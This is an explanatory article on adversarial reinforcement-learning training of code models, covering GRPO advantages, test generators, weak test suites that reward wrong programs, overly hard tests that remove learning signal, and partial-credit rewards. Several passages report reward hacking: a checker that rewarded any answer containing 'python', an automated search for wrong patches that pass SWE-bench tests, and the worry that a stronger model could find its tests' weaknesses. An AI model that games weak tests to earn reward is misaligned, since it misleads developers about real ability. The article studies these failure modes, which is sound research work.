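# Tests that are too easy or too hard in the adversarial training of code models

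## How code models are trained on test results, and what a test generator adds

A code model is a language model that writes programs. After it has learned from a large body of text and code, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and the training procedure makes programs that pass more likely and programs that fail less likely. In adversarial training, a second language model, the test generator, writes the tests and receives a reward when the programs fail. The main adversarial systems date from 2025 and 2026, and how well they work depends a great deal on how hard the tests are.

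### From test results to a training step

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function, by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language model training, gives the example of a function fib(n) that should return the nth Fibonacci number. Separate test cases require fib(0) to equal 0, fib(1) to equal 1, and fib(10) to equal 55. Several such cases make a test suite, and the share of them that a program passes is its pass rate.

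Training needs a single number, the reward, for each program. The simplest reward is 1 if the program passes every test case and 0 otherwise. Some setups give partial credit in proportion to the pass rate. Either way, a computer can calculate the reward without a person or second model to judge the program.

A raw reward says little until one knows how the model's other attempts at the same problem turned out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that most of the systems below use, builds in that comparison. The code model writes several programs for one problem, and GRPO converts each program's reward into an advantage:

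advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the code model writes four versions of fib and only one passes all the test cases. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The program that passed gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. The training step then raises the probability of every token (the word fragments that make up the model's text) in the program that passed and lowers it for the tokens in the other three, by an amount that depends on the advantage. If three programs had passed and one had failed, each success would get +0.58 and the failure −1.73, so the rarer result gets the larger adjustment. These figures follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, which divides by the number of answers in the group when calculating the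 standard deviation. Dividing by one less would change 1.73 to 1.5 and leave the signs the same.

If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step. Lambert suggests that people first trying GRPO check whether each group contains both right and wrong answers.

### Why fixed tests run short

Tests usually come from the dataset and stay the same throughout training. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number at three to five test cases per problem, even in carefully curated benchmarks.

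The paper's example problem, threeSum, has eight human-written tests, but they still miss a bug. The task is to find every distinct triplet in a list of integers that adds up to a given target. The paper's code model wrote a program that passed all eight tests but does not skip repeated values properly. For the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and the target 0, it returns the triplet (−2, 1, 1) more than once. None of the eight test lists repeats numbers in a way that exposes the bug.

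More tests would help, but they are expensive to write by hand. In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) point out that the writer has to get every expected output right and also think of the edge cases where a subtly wrong program fails. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, consider hand-writing the most accurate method available but too expensive for anything beyond small benchmarks. Well-tested problems are therefore scarce. TACO, a collection of programming problems, has 25,433 entries, but only 6,318 remained when Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, kept those with adequate test coverage and at least one Python solution that passes every case. Software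 can produce fixed tests in bulk, and the CodeContests+ dataset has about a hundred generated cases for each of its 11,636 problems. However, Zhang, Yan and colleagues found many of those cases so alike that the extra tests helped much less than one would hope.

Even a good test suite eventually stops helping the code model improve. Once all the model's attempts at a problem pass every test case, the advantages for that problem are zero, even if some of the programs are wrong. The faulty threeSum program had already earned full reward, so further training on the same eight cases could never have exposed its error.

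### The adversarial loop

A test generator can supply new tests during training. In each round of Code-A1, the code model first writes eight programs for every problem in the batch. The test generator then reads the problem and one of the programs, and writes tests meant to break that program. This is white-box testing; a black-box test generator would get only the problem description. For each program, the test generator produces eight suites of five test cases. With 256 problems in a batch, one training step involves about 2,000 programs and 80,000 test cases.

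Many of those test cases are wrong because the test generator mispredicts the expected output. The training system therefore runs each test input through a reference solution, a program known to be correct, and compares its output with the predicted one. Code-A1 throws out tests that crash or duplicate another test in the suite. If only the expected output is wrong, it substitutes the reference solution's output and keeps the test, but still counts the mistake against the test generator. Lee and colleagues' system, UTRL, discards such tests.

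This check can accept tests whose inputs violate the problem's specification. If a problem specifies positive integers and a test supplies a negative one, the reference solution may still produce an output, and the test then counts as valid even though another correct program could reasonably produce a different output. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests of this type, which exposed wrong programs but also required verified-correct ones to handle inputs outside the specification. Zhang and colleagues guard against such tests by giving each problem a separate validator program that checks whether an input is legal.

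The code model's programs then run on the remaining tests. In an example from Lee and colleagues, three of five test cases agree with the reference solution, and four of six programs fail at least one of those three. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test generator gets a higher reward when they fail. The test generator's reward also includes a component for writing valid tests. In Code-A1, GRPO then updates both models before the next round, comparing programs with other programs for the same problem and test suites with other suites for the same program.

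Adversarial training is attractive because the difficulty of the tests should adjust automatically. Early on, the test generator is weak and writes simple tests, which suit a code model that still makes simple mistakes. Once the code model stops making those mistakes, the test generator can earn its reward only by writing harder tests.

Researchers have built this loop in several forms, some of which omit part of it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE in June 2025. In CURE, one model writes both programs and tests. It has no reference solution, so it judges generated tests using programs that pass all of the dataset's tests. UTRL followed in August 2025 with two models that train in turn. ATGen, described in *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), came in October 2025 and trains only the test generator, against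 programs sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Li, Dai and colleagues worried that a test generator trained on a fixed set of buggy programs would never train on bugs harder than those in the set. Code-A1 (March 2026) trains two models together. *ACE* (May 2026) has one model alternate between the roles and write test inputs without expected outputs. TCS (Xu and colleagues, September 2026) also uses one model, and teaches it to write valid tests before rewarding tests that break programs. CURE and TCS reward programs only on the dataset's tests, so a bad generated test cannot directly reward a wrong program. In UTRL and Code-A1, the generated tests set the code model's reward, so their quality matters more.

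### What makes a generated test useful

A test is valid if it runs without error and its expected output agrees with the reference solution. A test generator's validity is the share of its tests that are valid. A test's difficulty is how often the code model's programs fail it. For the Fibonacci function, a test that checks whether fib(1) = 1 is valid but trivial, because a program that returns its input would pass it. That program would also pass tests for fib(0) = 0 and fib(5) = 5, but it would fail one for fib(10) = 55. A test for fib(10) = 54 would be very difficult but worthless, because every correct program would fail it.

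Difficulty in this sense depends on the code model, so researchers also want a measure that stays the same when the model changes. One such measure is the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted bugs that a test suite detects. To compute it, researchers make many copies of a correct program and put a small bug in each, such as a "less than" where "less than or equal" belongs.

Neither validity nor mutation score is enough alone to judge a test generator. It can reach high validity with trivial tests, and a high mutation score with a few intricate valid tests among many wrong ones. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the two when evaluating Code-A1. Before any adversarial training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model from Alibaba, scored 28.73% for test accuracy and 51.25% for mutation score, for a product of 14.72%.

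Xu and colleagues put the same requirement into mathematics. They consider a system that picks one of several candidate programs by counting how many generated tests each one passes. Let α be the chance that a generated test has a wrong expected output. Let δ be the chance that a test is correct and catches a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If at least one candidate is correct, the tests are independent and δ is larger than α, then the probability of picking a wrong program is at most

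(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

for N candidates and K tests. With ten candidates and a hundred tests, a margin of 0.4 between δ and α keeps that probability to about 0.3%. A margin of 0.1 guarantees nothing, because the expression comes to more than 1. Trivial tests have a low α but a δ near zero as well; difficult tests with wrong answers push α up. Either fault eats the margin. During training the check against a reference solution removes most of α, which leaves δ as the quantity that is harder to secure.

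Researchers disagree about how hard it is for a model to write such tests. The CURE team, Wang and colleagues, argue that writing a useful test takes much less than writing a full solution, since the model needs only the answer for one input, not a general algorithm. Li and colleagues think the task requires about as much reasoning as writing the program, because the model must both derive the correct output and spot the flaw it is targeting. The Qwen scores support the second view, at least for small models. The same model that scored 28.73% for test accuracy scored 71.95% on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different problem sets.

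Giving the code model and the test generator opposed rewards does not by itself keep the tests at a useful level of difficulty. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues warn that a weak test generator may write trivial tests, so that the code model gets more reward than its programs deserve and learns the wrong lesson. They also warn that a strong test generator may write tests so difficult that the code model has no signal to learn from.

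## How easy tests reward wrong programs

Suppose the code model writes eight programs for one problem. Two are correct, four give the right answer on ordinary inputs but fail on edge cases such as an empty list or a repeated number, and two are plainly broken. Only a program that passes every test case gets a reward of 1.

If the test suite has no edge cases, six programs pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of +0.58 and each broken one −1.73. The four faulty programs that pass get the same advantage as the two correct ones, so two thirds of the positive advantage goes to wrong code.

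When the suite includes edge cases, only the two correct programs pass. The mean drops to 0.25, each correct program gets +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The table also includes a suite so simple that even the broken programs pass.

| Test suite | Programs that pass | Mean reward | Advantage, correct (2) | Advantage, fail on edge cases (4) | Advantage, broken (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge cases | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
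| With edge cases | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Every program passes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Misleading tests, useless tests and the reward curve

The first and last suites in the table are both too easy, but they harm training in different ways. Training on the suite without edge cases makes the model more likely to write near-miss programs. It also makes the model less likely to write broken ones, which may be most of what a weak model needs early in training. Training on the suite that every program passes wastes computing time and leaves the model unchanged.

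Once the code model stops writing broken programs, a test suite without edge cases goes from misleading to useless. All eight attempts then pass, whether they are correct or near-misses, so the share of near-misses in the model's output stays the same.

Wrong programs can still be rewarded when tests give partial credit. Suppose the reward is the pass rate on five test cases, and that correct programs pass all five, near-misses pass four and broken programs pass one. Their advantages are +1.00, +0.33 and −1.67. The suite catches the near-misses, but the training step still makes them more likely because they score above the group's average. This applies to Code-A1, which rewards programs by pass rate.

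The mean reward, which people usually watch during training, is highest in the table for the suite from which the model learns nothing and lowest for the suite from which it learns most. A rising reward can mean that the programs are getting better, that the tests are getting easier, or that the model is writing more of the wrong programs that the tests accept. In adversarial training the programs and the tests both change at every step, so it is impossible to tell from the reward alone which of these is happening. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Code-A1's test generator for validity alone, for instance, the code model's reward went up because the tests had become trivial.

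Changing the tests can change a score substantially even when the programs stay the same. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 64 programs per problem from eight open models and strengthened the tests over three rounds. The programs' pass@1, the chance that a single sampled program passes all the tests, fell from 43.80% to 31.22%. Some of that drop may come from faulty tests, since the method screens new tests mainly by discarding those that fewer than 10% of the sampled programs pass. A team that saw only the two scores might conclude that its model had become much worse.

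Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training reward with real progress. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and the MBPP+ project generated roughly a hundred more for each. Zhang trained copies of a small Qwen code model (1.5 billion parameters) on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Over 400 steps, the runs on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on tasks outside the training set, where the runs trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind. The additional reward therefore corresponded to no additional ability, which Zhang could detect only with a separate set of tests that the training never used.

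### A faulty program that passes every human-written test

Code-A1's faulty threeSum program is nearly correct, but it can return the same triplet twice. It sorts the list and takes each number in turn as the first of a triplet. It then places a pointer at each end of the remaining numbers and adds the three values. It moves the left pointer right if the sum is too small, and the right pointer left if the sum is too large. When the sum equals the target, the program records the triplet and moves both pointers inward by one place.

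The reference solution works the same way, except that after recording a triplet it moves each pointer past any copies of the number it just used. The faulty program leaves out this step.

On the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with target 0, the program starts with −2 and puts its pointers on the first and fourth 1. The sum is 0, so it records (−2, 1, 1). The pointers move to the second and third 1, the sum is still 0, and the program records the same triplet again. The pointers then cross and the search ends, leaving a duplicate in the answer.

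The bug is easy to miss because it appears only when, after a match, the next number on each side equals the one just used on that side. Three 1s would not trigger it, since the pointers would meet on the middle one and stop.

The eight human-written tests look reasonable. They include an empty list, two lists with no valid triplet, and an eleven-number list with nine valid triplets. The long list even contains two zeros and two −1s. When the program starts from −4, it finds (−4, 0, 4) and moves the left pointer to the second zero. But the right pointer has also moved, from 4 to 3, so the sum misses the target and no duplicate appears. Tracing the program by hand gives the expected answer on all eight tests.

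Wang and colleagues also print the tests that their test generator wrote for this problem before and after adversarial training. The faulty program passes all eight of the earlier tests. One of them, [0, 0, 0, 0], would expose the bug if it had one more zero. After training, the test generator wrote lists such as [−2, 0, 0, 2, 2] and [−4, 2, 2, 2, 2], and the program fails six of the eight new tests, passing only [0, 0, 0, 0], which appears again, and [−100, 50, 50, 50]. Its pass rate drops from 100% to 25%, while a correct program would pass all eight tests both times.

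### How often wrong programs pass

Several groups have measured how many wrong programs pass common test sets, though they count different things. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, are wrong. In the older CodeContests dataset, it reports, 46% of passing programs have the right logic but run too slowly to pass the human-written tests. Fewer wrong programs pass the tests in MBPP. In Zhang's experiment, 15.3% of the untrained model's passing programs failed the extra tests, and a closer audit of programs rewarded during training found that only about half of those that failed the extra tests were wrong. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, inputs that broke the task's rules, differences of convention or time limits.

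Programs that a contest site has accepted can still be wrong. *Codehacks* (2025), a paper about tests that break contest submissions, describes a check of 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems from the Japanese site AtCoder. Additional random tests exposed at least one wrong program on 43.1% of the problems. The share of wrong programs could be far smaller, since a problem is counted even if only one of its accepted programs is wrong.

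For larger software tasks, the evidence comes from deliberate attacks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites an automated attacker that looked for wrong code changes that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and for 18.4% when allowed only one attempt per task. These figures don't measure how often training would reward wrong changes, because a code model in training isn't looking for them in this way, at least at first.

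The most useful measurement for training is the share of passing programs that are correct, which He and colleagues call precision. They compared existing test sets with HardTests, their own collection of tests for 26,600 contest problems. The table gives the precision for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Level 1 is for beginners, and higher levels are harder.

| Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
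|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96% | 76% | 54% | 18% |
| CodeContests | 93% | 64% | 39% | 11% |
| HardTests | 95% | 95% | 71% | 56% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the programs that pass TACO's tests are wrong. Even tests that reject most wrong programs can produce this result. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, about 83% of the passing programs are wrong. A stronger model gets more reliable rewards from the same tests because more of its programs are correct. Of GPT-4o's programs that pass TACO's tests at the same difficulty level, 63% are correct. The risk of rewarding wrong code is therefore greatest on problems the model can barely solve, which are also the ones it has most to learn from.

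### HardTests and the effect on training

He et al. built HardTests on the observation that a language model is bad at writing large, valid test inputs directly but fairly good at writing small programs that generate them. They used GPT-4o in up to three ways for each problem. First, it wrote ten small inputs modelled on the examples in the problem statement. Next, it wrote a program to produce random inputs within the allowed ranges. If the answers fell into categories such as "yes" and "no", it wrote one such program per category, so that the tests did not all have the same answer. Finally, it described some flawed solutions, worked out which inputs would make each one fail or run too slowly, and wrote programs to generate them.

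A separate checking program, also written by GPT-4o, rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions, and He and colleagues keep a problem's tests only if two of those solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The whole process costs about $0.23 per problem.

A later poster on the work, *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of a program that passes easy tests but fails on an input designed to make it fail. The problem gives a row of squares with different heights and asks for the longest run of moves to the right that never goes uphill. A simple program starts from each square in turn and moves right until the next square is higher. With 20 squares, or with random heights, it finishes quickly and passes. With 100,000 squares whose heights fall steadily from left to right, it continues to the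 end of the row from every starting square, which takes about five billion steps, so it runs out of time.

To see whether such tests improve training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO twice, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests, using the same 5,000 or so problems and the same settings. They evaluated the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs is correct.

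| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained on HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

After training on TACO's tests, the model was slightly worse at solving problems on the first try than it was without training. But the pass@1 differences are small, given that each of the 105 problems accounts for almost a full percentage point. The gain in pass@10 is more convincing because it amounts to nine more problems solved.

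Easy tests may not explain the whole difference, because TACO's tests also reject more correct programs. They accepted 79% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct programs on average, against 92% for HardTests, so training on TACO probably rewarded some wrong programs and rejected some correct ones. The same problem affects an experiment in *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the old CodeContests tests and on a filtered set of improved ones. The improved tests raised LiveCodeBench scores from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. But the old tests rejected nearly every correct program on more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems checked, so much of that gain may have come from removing wrong tests.

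### How much false reward training can tolerate

Other results suggest that training can tolerate many wrong test results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while swapping every pass and fail in a randomly chosen fraction of groups. With up to 20% of groups corrupted, the final score stayed within one point of clean training, and with 30% it was about two points lower. From 40% onwards, it dropped sharply.

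Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of each advantage. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. When 20% of groups are reversed, it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. In the experiments, errors in single programs' results did more harm than reversed groups because they change which programs rank highest within a group. With 10% of programs affected, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

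Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general rule. Let TPR be the share of correct programs that the tests accept, FPR the share of wrong programs that they accept, and J the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

The expected advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their model predicts that as long as J is positive, wrong programs gradually disappear and errors only slow this down. Learning stops at J = 0, and the code model gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model writing Python showed the same boundary.

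The suite without edge cases should be good enough by this rule, but only because it rejects the two broken programs. It accepts both correct programs and the other four wrong ones, the near-misses, so J is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. Dividing by 0.433 gives an advantage gap of 0.77 in favour of correct programs, averaged over all the wrong ones. The near-misses get the same advantage as the correct programs, so for them the effective J is zero.

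In the same analysis, Rad and colleagues show that when several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start tends to displace the others. They prove this for correct approaches, but the training step depends only on the reward. A wrong approach that always passes the tests would earn the same reward as a correct one, so it could displace the correct approach if it started out more common.

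Random errors fall on a different program each time and partly cancel out, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Plesner and colleagues say that their random corruption does not represent such repeated errors. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than its rate, because random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may halt progress or undo it. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

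Zhang's experiment is the closest test of how ordinary weak test suites affect training, and its results are fairly reassuring. Programs that only the original tests accepted made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model did not drift towards them. Their share did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models either. The untrained models were already writing the same wrong answers, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes more than it taught new ones.

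The "python" case may differ because writing one word is much easier than solving the problem, so it earns more reward than an honest attempt. A near-miss program usually takes as much work as a correct one and earns the same reward, so the model has little incentive to switch from one to the other. However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the stronger suite would have rejected.

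Zhang's result is consistent with the one from HardTests. MBPP's tasks are easy, and fewer than one in ten rewarded programs were wrong once the audit removed the false alarms. On hard contest problems, most rewarded programs can be wrong. Zhang's models were also small, and a stronger model might find a weakness in its tests sooner.

The tasks with weak tests were easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this count closely matched their ranking by false reward during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Repairing the test suites of 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false reward.

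## How tests that are too hard remove the learning signal

Adding edge cases to a test suite takes reward away from near-miss programs, but the code model learns from the change only if some program in the group still earns a reward. Suppose it writes eight programs for a harder problem, of which six are near-misses and two are broken. If the suite has no edge cases, the near-misses pass, so training favours them over the broken programs. Adding edge cases makes all eight fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The stricter suite gives the right result for all eight programs, but the weaker one would have been more useful at this stage because it separates nearly working code from broken code.

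### How often a whole group gets the same reward

Let p be the code model's solve rate on a problem, and suppose that its G attempts are independent and earn all-or-nothing reward. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a uniform group, in which every program gets the same reward, is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight programs with a solve rate of 2%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98^8, or about 85%, and the chance that all pass is negligible. At a solve rate of 50%, all eight fail with probability 1/256 and all pass with the same probability, so the programs get the same result in fewer than 1% of groups.

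| Solve rate | Uniform groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

The top and bottom rows match because the formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a suite that 98% of programs pass leaves as many groups without a signal as one that 2% pass. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups in which every attempt fails as the central problem, because the model has not yet produced a success that training could reinforce. When every program passes, however, either the model has solved the problem or the tests cannot detect the remaining errors.

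A test generator can lower the solve rate by writing more test cases as well as harder ones. If a program has a 60% chance of passing any one test case and the cases are independent, 7.8% of programs pass a suite of five and 0.6% pass a suite of ten. The share of groups of eight programs that all get the same result then rises from 52% to 95%. Real test cases overlap, so the rise would be smaller. Test generators face the same problem. Xu and colleagues found that a small model rewarded only for tests that break wrong programs received almost no reward for long periods.

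Groups with a single success still carry a good deal of signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G programs pass, the GRPO update is the difference between the average direction that favours the passing programs and the average direction that favours the failing ones, multiplied by

√(k(G − k)) / G

This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight programs, it is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes groups with one success in eight, which are common on software-engineering tasks, as giving weak contrast. But one success still gives about two thirds of the largest possible multiplier, and the drop from one success to none is about twice as large as the drop from four to one.

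Larger groups make that last drop rarer but require more attempts per problem. In a simplified model with one parameter per problem, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 attempts at a solve rate of 50%, and 69 at 5%, to get 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give.

The model can still change when the advantage is zero, because many training setups add a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for drifting away from the model's starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. With such a penalty, training on tests that every program fails would pull the code model back towards its original behaviour.

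### Measurements from training

*SWE-growth* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, measured how often a group of attempts at the same task included both successes and failures, holding the tasks and models fixed. The share was 49.4% with four attempts per task and 55.3% with eight, so nearly 45% of the larger groups gave no signal. On 22.8% of the tasks, the model failed all eight attempts although a second model, used as its teacher, succeeded at least half the time. These tasks account for about half of the groups of eight that gave no signal, and faulty tests cannot explain these failures because the teacher passed the same tests.

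Other figures come from the formula. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that 43% of groups produce no gradient when a coding agent solves a task one time in ten, and 66% when it solves the task one time in twenty. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which covers GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), reports an initial success rate of about 6% and concludes that over 60% of groups of eight produce no gradient. That is probably an underestimate, because the calculation applies the average success rate to every task. If half the tasks had a solve rate of 12% and the rest had zero, the average would still be 6%, but 68% of groups would produce no gradient.

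Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of this spread from the published solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 215,608 maths problems. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would be uniform, and with 64 attempts, 17% would be. The model had failed all 64 of its logged attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Under the formula, neither set would give any signal at any group size.

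How much this slows learning is less certain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. But a model that is weaker for any reason will fail more problems, so the correlation does not show whether these failures caused the weaker performance or resulted from it.

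*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives evidence that missing signal only partly explains why models improve slowly on hard prompts. Its hardest prompts produced usable updates at an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Yet each of the 156 hard prompts examined produced a usable update in at least one of the five runs. The model also improved slowly on 35 of these prompts even though they had received at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt. More frequent updates would therefore not necessarily have solved the problem.

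### Three kinds of test that every program fails

Every program in a group may fail a test because the expected output is wrong, the problem is too hard for the model, or the input is so large that the programs run out of time. The rewards are the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

With all-or-nothing reward, a single wrong expected output in a suite fails every correct program, no matter how good the code model becomes. With partial credit, if no program produces the wrong answer, every program loses the same fraction of its reward, and the advantages are the same as they would be without the faulty test. But a program that does produce the wrong answer gets undeserved reward relative to the others.

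With a reference solution, a developer can identify these errors directly. Without one, a developer can only look for tests that suspiciously few programs pass, as Ruan and colleagues do. Their minimum pass rate of 10% also discards a valid test if only six of the 64 sampled programs are correct and the rest fail it.

Every correct program passes a valid test, so valid tests cannot push the solve rate below the share of programs that are correct. If the code model writes a correct program 10% of the time, at most 43% of groups of eight programs will have no success, even with a perfect test generator. If it does so 30% of the time, at most 6% will. A strong test generator can therefore do only limited harm on problems that the model sometimes solves, as long as its tests are valid.

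If the model never solves a problem, only its wrong programs can earn reward. When the test generator finds a flaw in every one, none earns reward and the learning signal disappears. Whether a valid test is too hard therefore depends on the problem as much as on the test generator. Easier tests would restore the signal by rewarding wrong programs again, while an easier problem would restore it without rewarding them.

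Timeouts fall between these cases. If the problem states a maximum input size and a time limit, a program that runs too slowly is wrong, and a large input within the limits is a valid test. If it states neither, a program that always gives the right answer can still fail, depending on the time limit of the system that runs the tests. Running the reference solution on the input helps only partly, because the reference may be much faster than other reasonable solutions.

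Some reward schemes penalize timeouts more than wrong answers. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) gives a program +1 for passing every test, −0.1 for failing a test and −0.5 for exceeding the time limit. A program with the right logic that runs too slowly therefore scores below a fast program with the wrong logic. Under this scheme, a test generator that writes very large inputs could push the code model towards quick wrong answers.

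### Partial credit

When every program in a group gets the same reward, the usual remedy is to reward each program by its pass rate. Suppose none of eight programs solves a problem, but four pass three of the five test cases and the other four pass one. All-or-nothing reward gives all eight zero, while pass-rate reward gives the first four 0.6 and the others 0.2. The resulting advantages of +1 and −1 provide a learning signal.

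This works only if the suite contains test cases that some of the programs pass. An adversarial test generator earns more reward as the pass rate falls, so training favors leaving those cases out. If it writes five valid cases that all eight programs fail, every pass rate is zero and the group is uniform again. In Code-A1, the better the test generator targets the bugs in each program, the less partial credit remains on problems the code model cannot solve.

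The test generator has more difficulty removing rewards that do not depend on correct output. *RLPF* (2026) scores failed programs by how far they get: −0.05 for no program, 0 for one that does not compile, +0.05 for one that crashes and +0.10 for one that runs but gives the wrong output. This separates failed programs early in training, when many do not run. Once every program runs but gives the wrong output, all earn 0.10 and the advantages return to zero.

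Even when partial credit produces an update, the update may not help. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares all-or-nothing reward with pass-rate reward by training three models with each, keeping the other settings the same. The experiments used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each program with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores on held-out problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset.

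| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass-rate reward made the DeepSeek model learn faster at first under GRPO, but the lead disappeared, and pass@16 ended lower in all four comparisons. Pass-rate reward also didn't lead to many newly solved problems. In the DeepSeek runs with GRPO, the two rewards led to the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the training problems.

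Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the sampled programs was correct and applied one small training step with pass-rate reward. The step barely raised the likelihood of a known correct program. When they added a rewritten correct program to the sampled group, the same step clearly raised that likelihood.

One of their examples shows how a high pass rate can mislead. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the numbers together and divides by each in turn. The product becomes so large that the program eventually runs out of time, but it still passes 84% of the test cases. Another program uses the right method but passes fewer cases because of a small bug. Training on pass rates favours the first program, even though it needs a different method and the second needs only a small repair.

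Li and colleagues asked another language model to sort the failed programs into those close to a correct solution and those using a fundamentally unsuitable approach. In 57.4% of the 392 groups, at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one. This result depends on that model's judgement, but it is consistent with the small-step experiment, in which the updates largely cancelled out.

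*Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a paper on training models to write less common programming languages, addresses a similar concern. Its method gives partial credit but sets every advantage in a group to zero unless at least one program earns the maximum reward. It deliberately discards the updates that partial credit would otherwise provide in groups where no program does.

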